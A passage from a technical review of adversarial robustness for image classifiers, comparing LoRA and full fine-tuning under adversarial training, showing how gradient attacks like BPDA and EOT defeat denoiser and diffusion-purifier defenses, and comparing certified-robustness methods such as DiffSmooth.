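All three models had 0% robust accuracy without adversarial training, so LoRA achieves most of the robustness gain of full fine-tuning. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy is lower than that of full fine-tuning by 2.5 points on ViT-B, 5.6 on ViT-S and 6.1 on Swin-B. Layer normalization changes these gaps by less than half a point. SAFT is slightly more robust than full fine-tuning on ViT-B, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting, but two to three points less robust on ViT-S and Swin-B.

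The gap was much larger on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. ViT-B had 14.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with full fine-tuning, 14.3% with SAFT and 4.9% with LoRA.

How much clean accuracy LoRA loses depends partly on the training objective. When Wang and colleagues used TRADES, which adds a term for clean images to the loss, LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached about 86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B. LoRA's accuracy under AutoAttack was still 3.4 points lower than that of full fine-tuning.

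### A few weights carry most of the adversarial gradient

SAFT is based on the observation that a small fraction of ViT-B's parameters accounts for most of the gradient during adversarial training. When Wang and colleagues added up the gradients, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total on CIFAR-10, 62% on CIFAR-100 and 64% on TinyImageNet. The share was only 43% in ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network.

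To test whether the model needs these weights, they set the weights to zero in the fully fine-tuned ViT-B. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas zeroing a random 5% of weights lowered it only to 39.48%. But zeroing the selected weights also reduced clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they matter for much more than robustness. Because zeroing also erases what was learned in pretraining, resetting the weights to their pretrained values would have been a better test of what adversarial training added.

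A second experiment gives stronger support to the method. Wang and colleagues trained 5% of the weights each time but selected them in different ways:

| How they chose the 5% | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest pretrained weights | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Largest gradients on attacked images | 82.55 | 44.41 |

The selections based on clean and attacked images shared 31% of their weights, but their accuracy under attack differed by 19 points. The attack used has little effect on which weights are selected, since selections based on four different attacks overlapped by 83% to 92%. Selecting only 1% of the weights still gave 40.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a point below the result with 5%.

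The selection changes during training. When they recalculated it after ten epochs, only 56% of the selected weights were in the original set. Updating the selection during training might therefore improve the result, but they did not try this.

### Is the rank too low?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the updates needed for robustness are sparse and do not fit within LoRA's low rank. A sparse update can have a high rank. For example, changing 768 weights in a 768 × 768 matrix, one in each row and column, produces an update of rank 768. LoRA at rank 32 trains 49,152 weights for the same matrix, but its update cannot exceed rank 32.

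If this limit were the main obstacle, raising the rank should close most of the gap. Wang and colleagues tested only rank 32, but Yuan and colleagues varied the rank with ViT-B on CIFAR-10. Their method, FullLoRA, uses LNLoRA in the attention and feed-forward layers, the first layer (which reads the image patches), and the final classification layer.

| Update | Trainable weights | Clean | AutoAttack |
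|---|---|---|---|
| FullLoRA, rank 8 | 1.27M | 84.52 | 45.10 |
| FullLoRA, rank 16 | 2.46M | 85.93 | 45.82 |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.85M | 87.12 | 46.94 |
| FullLoRA, rank 64 | 9.62M | 86.82 | 47.12 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15M | 82.83 | 48.26 |

Raising the rank improves robustness, but with quickly diminishing returns. Rank 8 was 3.2 points less robust than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank to 64 recovered two of those points, but only 0.2 came from the step from 32 to 64. The placement of the updates also matters. At rank 32, plain LoRA had 45.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Extending it to the first and final layers raised this to 46.3%, and adding the normalization raised it to 46.9%.

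The learning rate may explain some of LoRA's poor results. Wang and colleagues give a single initial rate of 0.04 for their models, whereas Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of language models, cites earlier work in which LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning was. At 0.04, B may grow too slowly for LoRA to make full use of its low rank.

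With the higher learning rate, Yuan and colleagues saw no collapse on TinyImageNet. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.4% for plain LoRA at rank 32 and 22.1% for full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, LoRA's clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher than full fine-tuning's, whereas it was 5.5 points lower in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The two groups started from somewhat different models, with 98.7% and 96.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 before adversarial training, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference. But the collapse is not inevitable at rank 32. A smaller gap seems to remain, since LoRA was still 3.1 points less robust than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at the higher rate.

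The starting values of the two small matrices can matter even when the rank stays the same. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed AdvLoRA, which sets these values by grouping the columns of W0 into as many clusters as the rank. It fills the matrices with the cluster centres and the columns' distances from them, then adjusts the matrices until their product is close to W0, and multiplies that product by a small trainable factor.

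Ji and colleagues tested this on BLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. On attacked photos from the MSCOCO dataset, they measured mean recall, which reflects how often the right match appears among the top results. It was 76.1% with AdvLoRA, 73.7% with full fine-tuning and 57.7% with plain LoRA. AdvLoRA and plain LoRA both had rank 10 and 2.8 million trainable weights, so rank cannot explain the 18-point difference. Plain LoRA did no better after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and Ji and colleagues suggest it got stuck in a poor local optimum. Rank also made little difference to AdvLoRA on another dataset, Flickr30K. But their attacks had a budget of only 1/255, and a larger budget might require a higher rank.

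DoRA, a variant of LoRA, separates each weight matrix into magnitudes and directions and applies the low-rank update to the directions. At rank 32 on ViT-B, it reached 40.3% under AutoAttack, between LoRA's 38.6% and SAFT's 41.6%. Wang and colleagues take the remaining gap to SAFT as further evidence that low rank is the problem. However, DoRA also trains the magnitudes, and rescaling every column of a matrix by a different amount can produce a full-rank change. DoRA may improve on LoRA because it escapes the rank limit, or simply because it is easier to train.

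Work on language models suggests that low rank can be a limitation even without attacks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a study in which full fine-tuning produced updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update. In another comparison, which used the same training procedure for both methods, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Some of the gap in adversarial training may therefore come from a disadvantage that LoRA also has in ordinary training. To measure how much is due to rank, researchers would have to test several ranks and tune the learning rate separately for each.

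### Training with a few images per class

Low-rank updates are also popular when the defender has very few labelled images. CLIP can classify an image without training on the task, by comparing the image with a short description of each class. A low-rank update then adapts CLIP to the task, and adversarial training can make the adapted model more robust.

AdvCLIP-LoRA, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, adds rank-2 LoRA to all the weight matrices of CLIP's image and text encoders. For each batch, training strengthens the adversarial perturbation over several steps, then updates A and B once. With 16 ImageNet images per class and ten perturbation steps per batch, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 57.6%, compared with 5.5% for ordinary LoRA. Clean accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 73.4%. The attack's budget was 2, presumably out of 255, so the result is not comparable with those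 at 8/255, but it shows that a very low rank can provide substantial robustness to small perturbations.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also prove that a version of the loop with one improvement per batch approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the worst-case loss. The proof assumes the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, so the attacker has only one peak to find. Deep networks do not generally satisfy this assumption, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

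Adversarial training with so few images can also fail completely. In *DAC-LoRA* (2025), Umrajkar trained CLIP with four images per class from Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. With ordinary PGD training, clean accuracy collapsed to 4.8%. Umrajkar's method, DAC-LoRA, avoids this by starting with weak attacks and gradually strengthening them. It measures how much further an attack could raise the loss:

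c(x) = ε ‖∇L‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, ∇L⟩

Here x₀ is the original image, x is the attacked one and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at x. The first term estimates the largest increase in the loss available within the budget, and the second estimates how much of that increase the attack has already achieved. PGD stops once c falls below a threshold that decreases steadily during training. Attacks early in training therefore stop after a few steps, while later ones must come close to the strongest perturbation PGD can find. The loss also includes a term that keeps the model's features for the clean and attacked images similar.

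With this schedule, accuracy on Oxford Pets was 82.0% on clean images and 44.5% under attack. Umrajkar's description of the experiment gives the attack's budget as 8/255, but the supplementary results list 44.5% at 2/255 and 27.5% at 8/255. The clean baseline is also doubtful, because Umrajkar lists 81.0% for ordinary LoRA and Ghiasvand and colleagues list 90.0%. The two papers' other four-image baselines for the same CLIP model match to the second decimal, so 81.0% is probably a copying error and the method probably lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

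Training can avoid a collapse without gradually strengthening the attack. Ghiasvand and colleagues also used four images per class from Oxford Pets, but with no such schedule, and kept 91.2% accuracy on clean images and 82.0% under their PGD attack.

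## The denoiser and the model as one network

A denoiser D and a frozen model F together compute a single function, F(D(x)). If D is differentiable, an attacker who has the weights of both can run PGD on the composed network, as on any other deep network. The chain rule gives the gradient the attacker needs:

∇L(x) = J_D(x)ᵀ · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to F's own input, taken at the denoised image. J_D is the Jacobian of D, a matrix of how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. Standard deep-learning software computes the product automatically. The attacker can treat the denoiser as extra layers in front of F, even though it was trained separately. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that gradients through the combined network are often enough to defeat a smooth, differentiable preprocessor.

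The argument establishes what the attacker can compute. The damage from the attack also depends on J_D, which can shrink a perturbation, enlarge it or leave its size unchanged.

### A worked case with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x1 and x2, and the frozen model computes the score 3x1 − x2. Its weights are w = (3, −1). An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε lowers the score most by subtracting ε from x1 and adding ε to x2. The score then falls by 3ε + ε = 4ε.

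If a front end replaces both pixels with their average, the score of the whole system becomes x1 + x2, since three times the average minus the average is twice the average. The old attack leaves the average unchanged, so it doesn't change the score, and the system would appear completely protected in a grey-box test. An attacker who differentiates through the front end finds the weights (1, 1) instead of (3, −1), subtracts ε from both pixels and lowers the score by 2ε.

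The front end has therefore halved the largest change to the score that an attacker can cause, a much smaller improvement than the grey-box test suggests. Even so, the system may not be more robust, because averaging also changes the scores of clean images. Suppose the model accepts an image when its score is above 0.8. The image (0.6, 0.6) scores 1.2 with or without the front end, and the change per pixel needed to bring it down to 0.8 rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The image (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.4 without the front end but only 1.0 with it, and the change needed falls from 0.15 to 0.1. The second image becomes easier to attack because the front end removes a difference between the pixels that the model was using as evidence.

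### When a front end is also a low-rank update

Some front ends are the same thing as an update inside the model. Take a linear front end that adds a low-rank correction to its input, D(x) = x + QAx, where A is an r × k matrix and Q is k × r. If the model's first layer multiplies its input by W0, the result is

W0(x + QAx) = W0x + (W0Q)Ax = (W0 + BA)x, with B = W0Q

This is a LoRA update of rank r on the first layer. For the averaging front end, A = (1, −1) and Q is a column containing −0.5 and 0.5. Then B is −2, and the update BA = (−2, 2) changes the weights from (3, −1) to (1, 1). Whether a defender installs the front end or the update, the output is the same for every image, and so is the best attack.

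Conversely, turning an update into a front end requires a Q that satisfies W0Q = B. ViT-B/16 cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. The first layer, the patch embedding, turns them into 768 features, so W0 is a 768 × 768 matrix. If W0 is invertible, Q = W0⁻¹B works for any B, and every low-rank update to the patch embedding is also a linear front end that treats each patch separately.

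If W0 is close to singular, Q may contain very large numbers, and the front end's output may fall outside the range of valid pixel values. This is harmless when the defender runs the model, but a customer who has to upload an ordinary image file to someone else's model would have to clip and round the values, which breaks the equivalence.

The overlap is also limited to the first linear layer. A U-net denoiser applies nonlinear operations and moves information between patches, and a low-rank update to the patch embedding can do neither. The LoRA updates described earlier change every layer of ViT-B, and a linear front end cannot in general reproduce them. It makes no difference to an attacker who has all the weights whether the added component is in front of the model or inside it, so any difference in robustness between the two designs must come from these structural differences or from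 the training.

### Breaking the denoisers of 2018

The representation-guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues was an early test of the argument. They had measured about 75% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks that ignored the denoiser, at a budget of 4/255. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, took the released code and weights and ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget. They could also pick a random wrong class for each image in advance and make the system output it every time. The attack needed no new technique because this denoiser is differentiable and has no randomness.

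In the same note, Athalye and Carlini broke Pixel Deflection, a front end that replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. Swapping pixels has no useful derivative, so they could not apply the chain rule directly. They used an approximation, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), and again reduced accuracy to 0%. Because the front end is random, they counted a targeted attack as successful only if the system gave the chosen class in nine runs out of ten, and 97% of attacks met this criterion.

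BPDA comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker runs the real front end on the way forward, so that F receives the image it would receive in use. On the way back, the attacker replaces the front end with a simpler function that has a derivative. A denoiser is supposed to return something close to its input, so the simplest choice is the identity, whose Jacobian changes nothing:

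∇L(x) ≈ g, taken at D(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Using the simpler function in both the forward and backward passes works much less well, and fails completely against some defenses.

The identity is a good substitute only if D has roughly the same derivative, and D(x) being close to x does not guarantee this. In the two-pixel case, the front end returns (0.6, 0.6) unchanged, but BPDA with the identity would still use the old weights (3, −1) and change the pixels in opposite directions, which would not move the score. A defense that withstands BPDA may therefore still fail against an attack that uses the true Jacobian. This matters for diffusion purifiers because many of their early evaluations relied on BPDA.

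Randomness calls for another technique, Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. When a front end draws fresh noise for each input, the gradient from one draw may point in a direction that is useless for the next. EOT averages the gradient over many draws:

∇ E[ L(F(D(x, noise))) ] = E[ ∇ L(F(D(x, noise))) ]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by running the front end on the current image, say, 20 times and averaging the 20 gradients before taking a step. The resulting image raises the loss on average, so the attacker does not need to know which noise the defender will draw.

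*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses presented at ICLR 2018 as secure against white-box attackers. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random, or too large or small for an attacker to use. Attacks using the techniques above defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially. The paper also lists warning signs for evaluators, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes failing.

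### A denoiser can weaken a robust classifier

If the denoiser is part of the network, its weaknesses become weaknesses of the system. Adding a denoiser to an adversarially trained classifier can therefore make the system less robust to a white-box attacker than the classifier was alone, which Zhou and colleagues call the robustness degradation effect. For example, three denoisers made the robust ResNet-18 described earlier much less robust.

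The same thing happened to three other robust classifiers. The figures below are their accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255, with the attack run through both networks. "Standard" is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and MMA and MART are later variants of it.

| Training of the classifier | Classifier alone | With Liao and colleagues' denoiser | With the jointly trained denoiser |
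|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.3% | 7.9% | 41.7% |
| MMA | 43.6% | 9.1% | 41.7% |
| MART | 48.5% | 11.0% | 46.8% |

Clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the standard classifier scored 82.4% without a front end and 82.6% with Liao and colleagues' denoiser.

The chain rule shows how this can happen. Adversarial training makes g small in the directions an attacker would use, but it does so for images that reach the classifier directly. If J_D enlarges a perturbation first, the perturbation can exceed the budget used to train the classifier. Zhou and colleagues blame two features of the usual training. The attacked images in the training set target the classifier alone, so they don't expose the denoiser's weaknesses, and the loss doesn't penalize a denoiser for being vulnerable to attack. They tested the first explanation by retraining two existing denoisers with their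 original losses on attacks computed through both networks. Robust accuracy rose significantly but remained below that of the classifier alone.

Their remedy, the joint adversarial training described earlier, recovers almost all of the lost robustness, but a front end that returned every image unchanged would recover all of it. For a classifier that is already robust, the experiment gives a reason to avoid ordinary denoisers but little reason to add the improved one.

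A poor evaluation can hide the effect. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) re-tested SODEF, a test-time defense that does not use a diffusion model. The classifier alone had 53.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SODEF appeared to raise accuracy to 57.8% when the attacker approximated the gradient as in SODEF's original evaluation, but accuracy fell to 49.3% when the attacker used the full gradient. Another front end, DISCO, had 47.2% accuracy under BPDA and 0% under an attack that differentiated through it directly.

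### Diffusion purifiers under more accurate gradients

Diffusion purifiers are much harder to attack than a U-net. DiffPure runs its diffusion model about 100 times on each CIFAR-10 image, so the composed network is very deep. Backpropagation normally keeps all intermediate results in memory, and for a network this deep they don't fit on ordinary graphics cards. Each step is also random. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists memory, randomness and vanishing or exploding gradients as the reasons AutoAttack fails against such purifiers.

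Nie and colleagues handled the memory problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation instead of storing the intermediate results. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. They measured DiffPure's 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 8/255, by running AutoAttack with these gradients.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a shortcut they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker differentiates through this shorter chain and then tests the result on the full one. Although the gradient is still approximate, PGD with EOT reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8% with the surrogate process, compared with 74.4% with the adjoint method. AutoAttack with the surrogate process reduced accuracy only to 63.6%,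 so PGD with many EOT samples can be a much stronger test of a random purifier than AutoAttack.

Gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving technique, makes the exact gradient feasible to compute. During the forward pass, the attacker stores only the image after each denoising step and the noise drawn at that step. During the backward pass, the attacker recomputes one step at a time, multiplies its derivative by the gradient carried over from the later steps, and then discards the intermediate results. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) used checkpointing with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples per step, and measured 45.8%. Doubling the steps gave 46.2% and doubling the samples gave 45.6%, so this kind of attack had probably reached its limit.

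Du, Hill and Cai (May 2026) published a further set of attacks with exact gradients in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their method keeps memory use on the graphics card constant however many steps the purifier takes, but it needs about twice the computing time. They also purified each attacked image 50 times rather than once and classified it by the average output, which makes the result nearly independent of chance.

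| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD with EOT | Exact | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD with EOT | Exact | 41.8% |

The differences among the last three figures are too small to read much into, since each figure comes from about 510 images and has a standard error of roughly 2 points. The fall from 70.6% does matter, because it leaves DiffPure well short of the adversarially trained model it had appeared to beat.

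Du and colleagues found similar drops elsewhere. On 100 ImageNet images at 4/255, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure had 22% accuracy, compared with the 40.9% that Nie and colleagues reported. The largest drop was for a purifier that uses an energy-based model, a network that gives less plausible images higher numbers. The purifier adjusts the image 1,500 times to lower this number, adding a little noise each time. Earlier evaluators could not differentiate through so many steps, so they used BPDA and measured 54.9% accuracy. With exact gradients, accuracy was 6.1%. BPDA was equally misleading for DiffPure, which kept 86.1% accuracy under BPDA with EOT in the same experiments.

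DiffPure's long chain seems to have protected it mainly by increasing the compute needed to get good gradients. When Li and colleagues made the backward process deterministic, cutting it from 100 steps to one lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.8%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 41%. With the usual random version, cutting the steps from 100 to 5 lowered robust accuracy from 45.8% to 31.3%, but clean accuracy fell even further, from 90.5% to 68.8%.

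Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) prove in *DiffBreak* that gradient attacks on such systems effectively target the diffusion model, making it produce images from an adversarial distribution. The weakness may therefore lie in the diffusion model, with the classifier working normally on the images it receives. They also designed an attack that uses smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes. In the tests of *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result is not comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack has no such per-pixel limit. The purifier that *TARO* proposes was substantially more robust.

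As with ordinary denoisers, training the purifier on attacks helps. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model to turn attacked and noised images back into clean ones, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points on average over DiffPure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, trained diffusion models on perturbations computed through the purifier and classifier together. With 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples, this raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.9% to 55.8%. The drawback is that the defender can no longer use an off-the-shelf purifier without training it.

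Attacks of this quality take a lot of computing. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image. Liu and colleagues spent about seven days on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 images of 224 × 224 pixels, or roughly 1.3 card-hours per image. The computing time may deter someone who wants to fool a system thousands of times, but it won't stop someone who needs only one image to work.

### Should the attacker know the noise?

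Even with exact gradients, the attacker still has to guess the noise that the purifier will draw. Liu and colleagues asked how much of the remaining robustness depends on this. They used DDPM, a standard diffusion model that adds noise to the image once at the start and again at every backward step, and revealed the noise to the attacker in stages:

| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
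|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| The noise added during the backward steps | 35.3% |
| All of it | 16.8% |

The 16.8% comes from a purifier with a smaller network than DiffPure's, though it is sometimes quoted as the latest figure for DiffPure. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) ran a similar experiment and measured 23.7% accuracy with the noise fixed, and 59.3% with fresh noise under PGD with EOT.

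Researchers disagree about what the lower figures mean. Liu and Wei regard them as the purifier's actual robustness and attribute the rest to a failure to find good attacks. They argue that EOT is a transfer attack because it searches for an image that fools the average over many draws, but the evaluator tests that image on a single draw, which is a different function. They found a correlation of only 0.17 between the perturbation that EOT finds and the one that works best when the noise is known. The correlation between perturbations found for two different fixed draws was 0.08.

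The opposing view goes back to the threat model of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which the attacker knows everything about the defense except the random numbers it will draw. If the defender draws them after receiving the image, the attacker can't use them to design the attack. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the stricter test, partly agree. They point out that an attacker might learn the seed of the random number generator, which would make the test realistic. But when they tried to find one perturbation that would work against 128 known draws at once, it raised the loss much less than a perturbation made for a single known draw. They conclude that randomness improves robustness because no single direction works well for every draw.

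The two-pixel model shows why both sides are partly right. If the averaging front end is replaced with one that swaps the two pixels with probability one half, the score is either 3x1 − x2 or 3x2 − x1. In this example, the threshold is 0.8, ε is 0.15, and the image is (0.6, 0.6), which scores 1.2 either way.

An attacker who knows the draw can lower the score by 4ε = 0.6, which is enough. An attacker who uses EOT finds the average weights (1, 1) and lowers the score by 2ε = 0.3 under either draw, which is never enough. An attacker can also prepare the attack for the unswapped case without knowing the draw. The system would pass the EOT test on this image and fail the fixed-noise test, but this attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding in one attempt.

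If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who can submit the same image five times has a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, chance of succeeding at least once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticize evaluations of diffusion purifiers that purify each attacked image only once, because they understate the risk from resubmission. They also argue that averaging gradients, as EOT does, weakens the attack when different draws need different perturbations. *DiffBreak* reports that diffusion purification collapses when the evaluation accounts for resubmission.

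A defender can remove the gamble by classifying the average output over many draws. In the example, the average score depends only on x1 + x2, so the gambler's attack does not change it and no attack can move it by more than 2ε. The averaged system is nearly deterministic, and its robustness no longer depends on the attacker guessing the draw. The tests by Du and colleagues with 50 purifications come close to this. Liu and Wei's objection to EOT applies much less to those tests, because the attack and the test both use an average. With a DDPM purifier, the same type as in the two fixed-noise experiments, accuracy was about 35%, compared with 17% to 24% for a single known draw. This suggests that averaging provides some additional protection. However, the purifiers were not identical, and a better search than EOT could still lower the 35% figure.

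How an evaluator counts successes can also make a defense look too weak. When Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure with the method from *DiffAttack* and classified each image by its average over 50 purifications, accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 46.9% in the original paper. They warn that counting an image as broken the first time one random purification fails makes an attack look too strong. That way of counting suits a system that allows repeated attempts, but it is too pessimistic for one that averages over purifications.

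J_D can explain the protection that remains with known noise. Liu and Wei found that a diffusion purifier moves images further from the clean original, raising the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. But with the noise fixed, it moves neighbouring images in almost the same way and brings them closer together, shrinking a cloud of slightly perturbed images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Purifiers that shrank the cloud more were also more robust. At the same noise level, three versions reduced small random perturbations to 28%, 23% and 20% of their size, and had 10.9%, 23.7% and 34.9% accuracy with known noise. The averaging front end has the same effect on a small scale, reducing the attacker's effect from 4ε to 2ε.

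### What the argument leaves open

A front end can still be as robust as any classifier. Let R be a robust classifier, and for each class choose one stock image that the frozen model F labels correctly. Let the front end D map each input x to the stock image for the class R(x). Then F(D(x)) = R(x) for every input, so the system has exactly the clean, robust and certified accuracy of R. On CIFAR-10, ten stock images and the most robust model in Bunzel's survey would give a system with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, far above that of the re-evaluated diffusion purifiers.

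Nobody would build this system, because F does no useful work in it. The stock image also keeps only the input's class, so a model that has to outline objects or read text could not work from it. As a mathematical example, though, the system shows that the limits of real front ends come from their size, their training and the need to preserve detail. It would also mislead a careless evaluator. Its output changes only when R's predicted class changes, so the gradient through D is zero almost everywhere and PGD finds no adversarial inputs. An attacker would have to target the class scores inside R instead of differentiating through D.

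The argument does not affect certificates either, since the smoothing theorem covers the composed network like any other classifier. Even an attacker who knows every weight in both networks cannot change the smoothed answer with a perturbation shorter than the certified radius. The dispute about randomness is also settled for smoothing, because the answer is a majority vote over many draws, whereas DiffPure normally uses one. However, the guarantee covers only short L2 perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3/255 to every value, well short of the usual 8/255. The 0.0% that one-step denoising scored against low-frequency attacks therefore does not contradict any certificate, since those attacks can exceed the radius.

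The argument does not favour adapters either. A model with weights W0 + BA is one differentiable network from the start, and a white-box attacker can run PGD through it without the special techniques that purifiers require. The feature adapter of Wu and colleagues collapsed under such an attack, much like the denoisers of 2018. However, researchers usually test the two designs differently. A LoRA update is part of the model, so they normally include it in the attack, but they have to decide whether to include a denoiser, and for years many did not. Comparing published figures for the two designs without checking whether the attack included the denoiser will make front ends look better than they are.

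Secrecy helps a private update as much as a private front end, so it is not a reason to prefer the front end, though it is sometimes offered as one. In the two-pixel case, an attacker who knows only the public weights (3, −1) does not change the score, whether the defender has hidden an averaging step in front of the model or the update (−2, 2) inside it. Both defenses depend on the attacker not knowing about them. Athalye and Carlini consider this a poor assumption, since any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defense. Even an attacker who cannot see the hidden part can often learn about it from the system's answers. If the system returns its score, three queries are enough here, one for the original image and one after changing each pixel, because the differences in score reveal the weights (1, 1). Real images need far more queries, but the method is the same for a hidden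 denoiser and a hidden adapter.

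## Certified robustness compared on the same task

Certificates make the two designs easier to compare than attacks do, because the result doesn't depend on whether the evaluator attacked the denoiser. Two papers from 2024 use certificates to compare modules inside a frozen model with denoisers in front of one. Fu and Wang call their method PEFTSmoothing, after "parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the general name for training small added modules. *Certifying Adapters*, by Deng, Hong and colleagues, introduces CAF (certifying adapters framework).

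On ImageNet, the best inserted modules do about as well as the best systems with denoisers. On CIFAR-10, both papers report more than 90% for low-rank updates and 32% to 77% for diffusion denoising at the same stated settings, but the figures above 90% probably refer to much smaller perturbations.

### Noise training and denoising on one backbone

Both papers set their own results beside figures copied from work on other classifiers. It is easier to see the effect of the defense when the architecture stays the same. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, list results of this kind for two ImageNet classifiers. In one version, training on noised images changes all of the classifier's weights. In the other, the classifier keeps its ordinary weights, and a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy in one step, as in the method of Carlini and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracy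 in percent at five L2 radii:

| Backbone | Defense | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Noise training | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion denoiser | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| BEiT-large | Noise training | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| BEiT-large | Diffusion denoiser | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The two defenses perform equally well at radius 0.5. Most of these figures come from 500 test images and have a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences up to radius 2.0 could be due to chance. At radius 3.0, noise training performs better on both backbones. Carlini and colleagues also found that their denoiser helped most at small radii and performed worse than the best noise-trained models at 3.0.

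The BEiT rows differ in image size as well as defense. Zhang and colleagues trained the noise-trained version on 224-pixel images, while the denoised version used 512-pixel images. Noise training also changes every weight, so its results are a rough target for an inserted module, but not evidence that a small module can match them.

Salman and colleagues reached 33% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71.1% by changing both the denoiser and the classifier. Zhang and colleagues reached 49.0% with the diffusion model and ResNet-50, so the better denoiser accounts for about 16 of the 38 points gained and the better classifier for about 22. The diffusion model also recovers 45 of the 48 points that an ordinary ResNet-50 lacks under smoothing.

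### DiffSmooth

Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by placing a denoiser in front of a noise-trained BEiT-large classifier. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.2%, about ten points below either method alone, because the classifier had been trained on noisy inputs and the denoiser removed the noise.

DiffSmooth, their own method, puts a little noise back. For each noisy copy of the input, the system

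1. denoises the copy in one step with the diffusion model;
2. makes m copies of the denoised image and adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ′ to each, where σ′ is no larger than σ apart from a small correction;
3. classifies these m images with the noise-trained classifier and averages the class probabilities;
4. casts one vote for the class with the highest average.

The votes from all the noisy copies then determine the certified radius in the usual way. With m = 21, DiffSmooth on BEiT-large had a certified accuracy of 77.2% at radius 0.5, 63.2% at 1.0 and 53.0% at 1.5. These are 6, 9 and 15 percentage points higher than for the denoiser with an ordinary classifier.

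DiffSmooth classifies 21 images for every vote, so some of the improvement could come from the extra computation. Zhang and colleagues checked this by allowing each method 10,000 classifications per image. DiffSmooth used 2,000 noisy copies with m = 5 and still certified 75.6% at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. The second round of noise helps only after denoising. On ResNet-50 without the diffusion model, adding the second round cut accuracy at radius zero from 56.8% to 32.0%.

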